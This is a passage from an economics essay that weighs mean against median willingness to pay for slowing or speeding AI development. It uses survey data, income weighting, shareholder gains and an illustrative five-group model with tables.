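The last row is calculated from the figures in the analysis. Of the 2,495 people with a recorded price, 323 wanted more than $1 million. Some were probably joking, some were rejecting the question, and some may have meant that no amount of money would change their mind. Excluding these 323 people treats them as having no opinion, though they may have the strongest opinions of anyone surveyed.

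Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a similar problem with the 12% of users who refused even $500 to give up AI for a month. They capped every user's value at $500, which keeps joke answers from distorting the mean but also hides how much the keenest users care. Any cap low enough to make a mean reliable may hide the strong preferences of the minority that one is trying to measure.

The mean asking price in the data-centre analysis is always far above the median, but the method made this apparent strong skew towards caution almost inevitable. The analysis counts every supporter as $0, including those who would have paid to get a data centre, so only opponents could name a large sum.

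The Virginia researchers also estimate that a $10,000 rebate for every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That might win a vote, because it would satisfy half of the people who did not already support the project. Fully compensating everyone would cost far more. If 22% of non-supporters want over $1 million each, the mean asking price for all non-supporters is at least $220,000, or 22 times the median.

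### Whose dollars count?

Asking prices in the Virginia survey rose with household income:

| Household income | Median price for supporting a data centre |
|---|---|
| Under $75,000 | $10,000 |
| $75,000–$150,000 | $25,000 |
| Over $150,000 | $50,000 |

The richest group asked for five times as much as the poorest, but if typical incomes in the three groups were $40,000, $110,000 and $200,000, each group asked for about a quarter of a year's income. The richest group therefore didn't necessarily dislike data centres five times as much. A dollar-weighted mean would still give its objection five times the weight of the poorest group's, while a person-weighted mean would treat the three groups about equally.

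Adsera and colleagues found the same pattern with free elections. People wanted more money to give up elections when their hypothetical income was higher, because each extra dollar mattered less to them while elections mattered just as much.

For AI, weighting preferences by dollars probably favours speed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, a good education and a professional or managerial job put less emphasis on safety than other respondents. The gains on AI shares also go mostly to the rich.

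With the log utility used in the earlier calculations, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's resources. An investor with $10 million in AI shares has about seven times the lifetime resources of an average American, so each of the investor's dollars would count as about one seventh of a dollar in a person-weighted mean. For a co-founder with $20 billion, the fraction would be less than one ten-thousandth.

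### How much of a share gain is a gain to society?

If 64% of about 270 million US adults would each pay $100 for a year's delay, they would pay about $17 billion in total. That is roughly 1% of Anthropic's value on the day it went public. Its shareholders might gain $175 billion if its profits came a year sooner, so on these figures they could bid about ten times as much as the whole majority.

But some of the shareholders' gain comes at other people's expense. Suppose a law firm pays its paralegals $1 million a year and replaces them with AI for $600,000, of which $400,000 is profit for the AI company. The law firm saves $400,000, and the paralegals lose $1 million in wages. If they quickly find equally good jobs, the total gain is $800,000. If they are unemployed for a year, the total loss is $200,000 (ignoring the value of their free time), even though the AI company's shares have gone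 up.

The paralegals' loss should give them a reason to want AI later, but people who haven't foreseen such a loss won't include it when they say what a delay is worth to them. The sum of everyone's answers would then include the profit but not the lost wages. Companies that lose customers to AI also have shareholders, and some of those losses will fall on the same pension funds that own AI shares. Foreign investors own part of every large American company, and their gains don't belong in an American mean.

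Share prices can also understate the benefits of speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the 20th century. Customers got most of the rest. If AI is similar, its users have much more to gain from speed than its shareholders do. But that benefit should appear in the value users themselves place on speed, so crediting it to shareholders as well would count it twice.

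### An illustration with five groups

The first table divides US adults into five groups and gives each a low, middle and high value of speed, which are illustrative rather than estimated. The ranges are wide because people's attitudes are a poor guide to how much they would pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a 2026 study of willingness to pay for AI agents, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but trust did not significantly predict the amount.

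| Group | Share of adults | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-worried | 2% | −$5,000 | −$15,000 | −$50,000 |
| Mildly cautious | 62% | −$20 | −$100 | −$200 |
| Indifferent | 35.7% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Near death | 0.2% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Large investors | 0.1% | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The 2% are the people who think extinction is likely and put AI among their top two issues. Their high value is what the value of a statistical life (VSL) implies for a p(doom) of 50% if a year's delay removes a hundredth of that risk. Their low value is a tenth of that, because during Covid-19 Americans gave up only about a ninth of what the VSL implied. The low value for people near death allows for cures taking years to reach patients.

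The investors' numbers are the least certain. If shares in Anthropic and Nvidia rose by 10%, their owners would gain $535 billion. If half of that went to 270,000 Americans, each would get about $1 million. The lower values allow for transfers and for investors who fear AI.

With W, M, D and I as the sizes of the four groups' payments, ignoring minus signs, the mean value of speed is

mean = −0.02W − 0.62M + 0.002D + 0.001I

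where W stands for the worried, M for the mildly cautious, D for the dying and I for the investors. The median is −M, because the person in the middle is always mildly cautious.

| Assumption | Median | Mean | Skew | The total favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values low | −$20 | −$42 | pro-caution | delay |
| All values middle | −$100 | −$102 | pro-caution | delay |
| All values high | −$200 | +$76 | pro-speed | speed |
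| Cautious groups high, pro-speed groups low | −$200 | −$1,054 | pro-caution | delay |
| Cautious groups low, pro-speed groups high | −$20 | +$1,088 | pro-speed | speed |
| All low, except mildly cautious at −$200 | −$200 | −$154 | pro-speed | delay |

With the middle values, the mean and the median are $2 apart. If each investor valued a year's speed-up at $210,000 instead of $200,000, the skew would become pro-speed, though the total would still favour delay until that value passed $302,000. The near-tie results from the particular middle values chosen, so it is not evidence that the true skew is small.

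In the last row, a change in the majority's own feelings reverses the skew. Changing the mildly cautious group's value from −$20 to −$200 lowers the median by $180 but the mean by only $112, so the mean ends up above the median even though the population has become more opposed to speed.

### Which assumptions reverse the result?

Person weighting turns the mean negative when all the values are high. If each of the investors' dollars counts as a seventh of a dollar, their $1 million becomes about $143,000, and the mean falls from +$76 to −$781. Both the skew and the total then favour caution. When only the pro-speed groups have high values, the mean stays positive after the same weighting, at about +$230. The dying patients account for most of that, and it is unclear how to weight their money. They have no future income, which makes each dollar worth more to them, but they may not live to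 spend it.

Switching from WTP to WTA changes the result in both directions. Take the middle values and multiply by seven for anyone who is owed compensation, except the investors, who would lose only money:

| Proposal | Median | Mean | Skew | Does the change pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay AI by a year | −$100 | +$258 | pro-speed | No |
| Speed AI up by a year | −$700 | −$2,274 | pro-caution | No |

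Neither proposal would raise enough money to compensate its opponents, so the present pace would continue in both cases. People's feelings about AI are the same in both rows. If the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) is anywhere near this large, the direction of the skew depends on which side has to pay.

The number of people who are truly worried about a catastrophe matters just as much. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. If 9% belonged to the worried group instead of 2%, the mean with the middle values would be −$1,145. But many of those people would pay far less than $15,000, since they have not made AI a priority in any other way.

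If we take everyone's stated p(doom) at face value, the mean lies well below the median. Even if a year's delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the VSL would imply a mean value of speed of about −$26,000 and a median of −$15,000. The value that investors and patients place on speed would be far too small to offset this. This result is doubtful because so few people act as if they believe their own estimates.

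The indifferent group may also be bigger than the table assumes. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans said AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Some of the people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast might pay nothing to slow it. If more than 14 of the 64 percentage points in that group would pay nothing, the median would be zero. If 22 points would pay nothing and everyone else had the middle values, the mean would be −$80. That would be a clearer pro-caution skew than before, even though fewer people would pay for delay.

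The table has no row for the 2–8% of people who say AI is moving too slowly and are neither dying nor rich. They affect the mean much less than the dying or the rich do. If 8% of adults would each pay $100 for speed, that would add only $8 to the mean, though $8 would be enough to reverse the skew in the near-tie.

A well-designed survey of the general public would improve the estimate for the mildly cautious but would include too few people from the other groups to settle theirs. Among 2,000 randomly chosen adults, about 40 would belong to the catastrophe-worried group, four would be near death and two would be large investors. A single unusual investor could change the result. Researchers would need to survey patients, shareholders and people with a high p(doom) separately, ask each group the same question about a year's delay, and weight the answers by group size.
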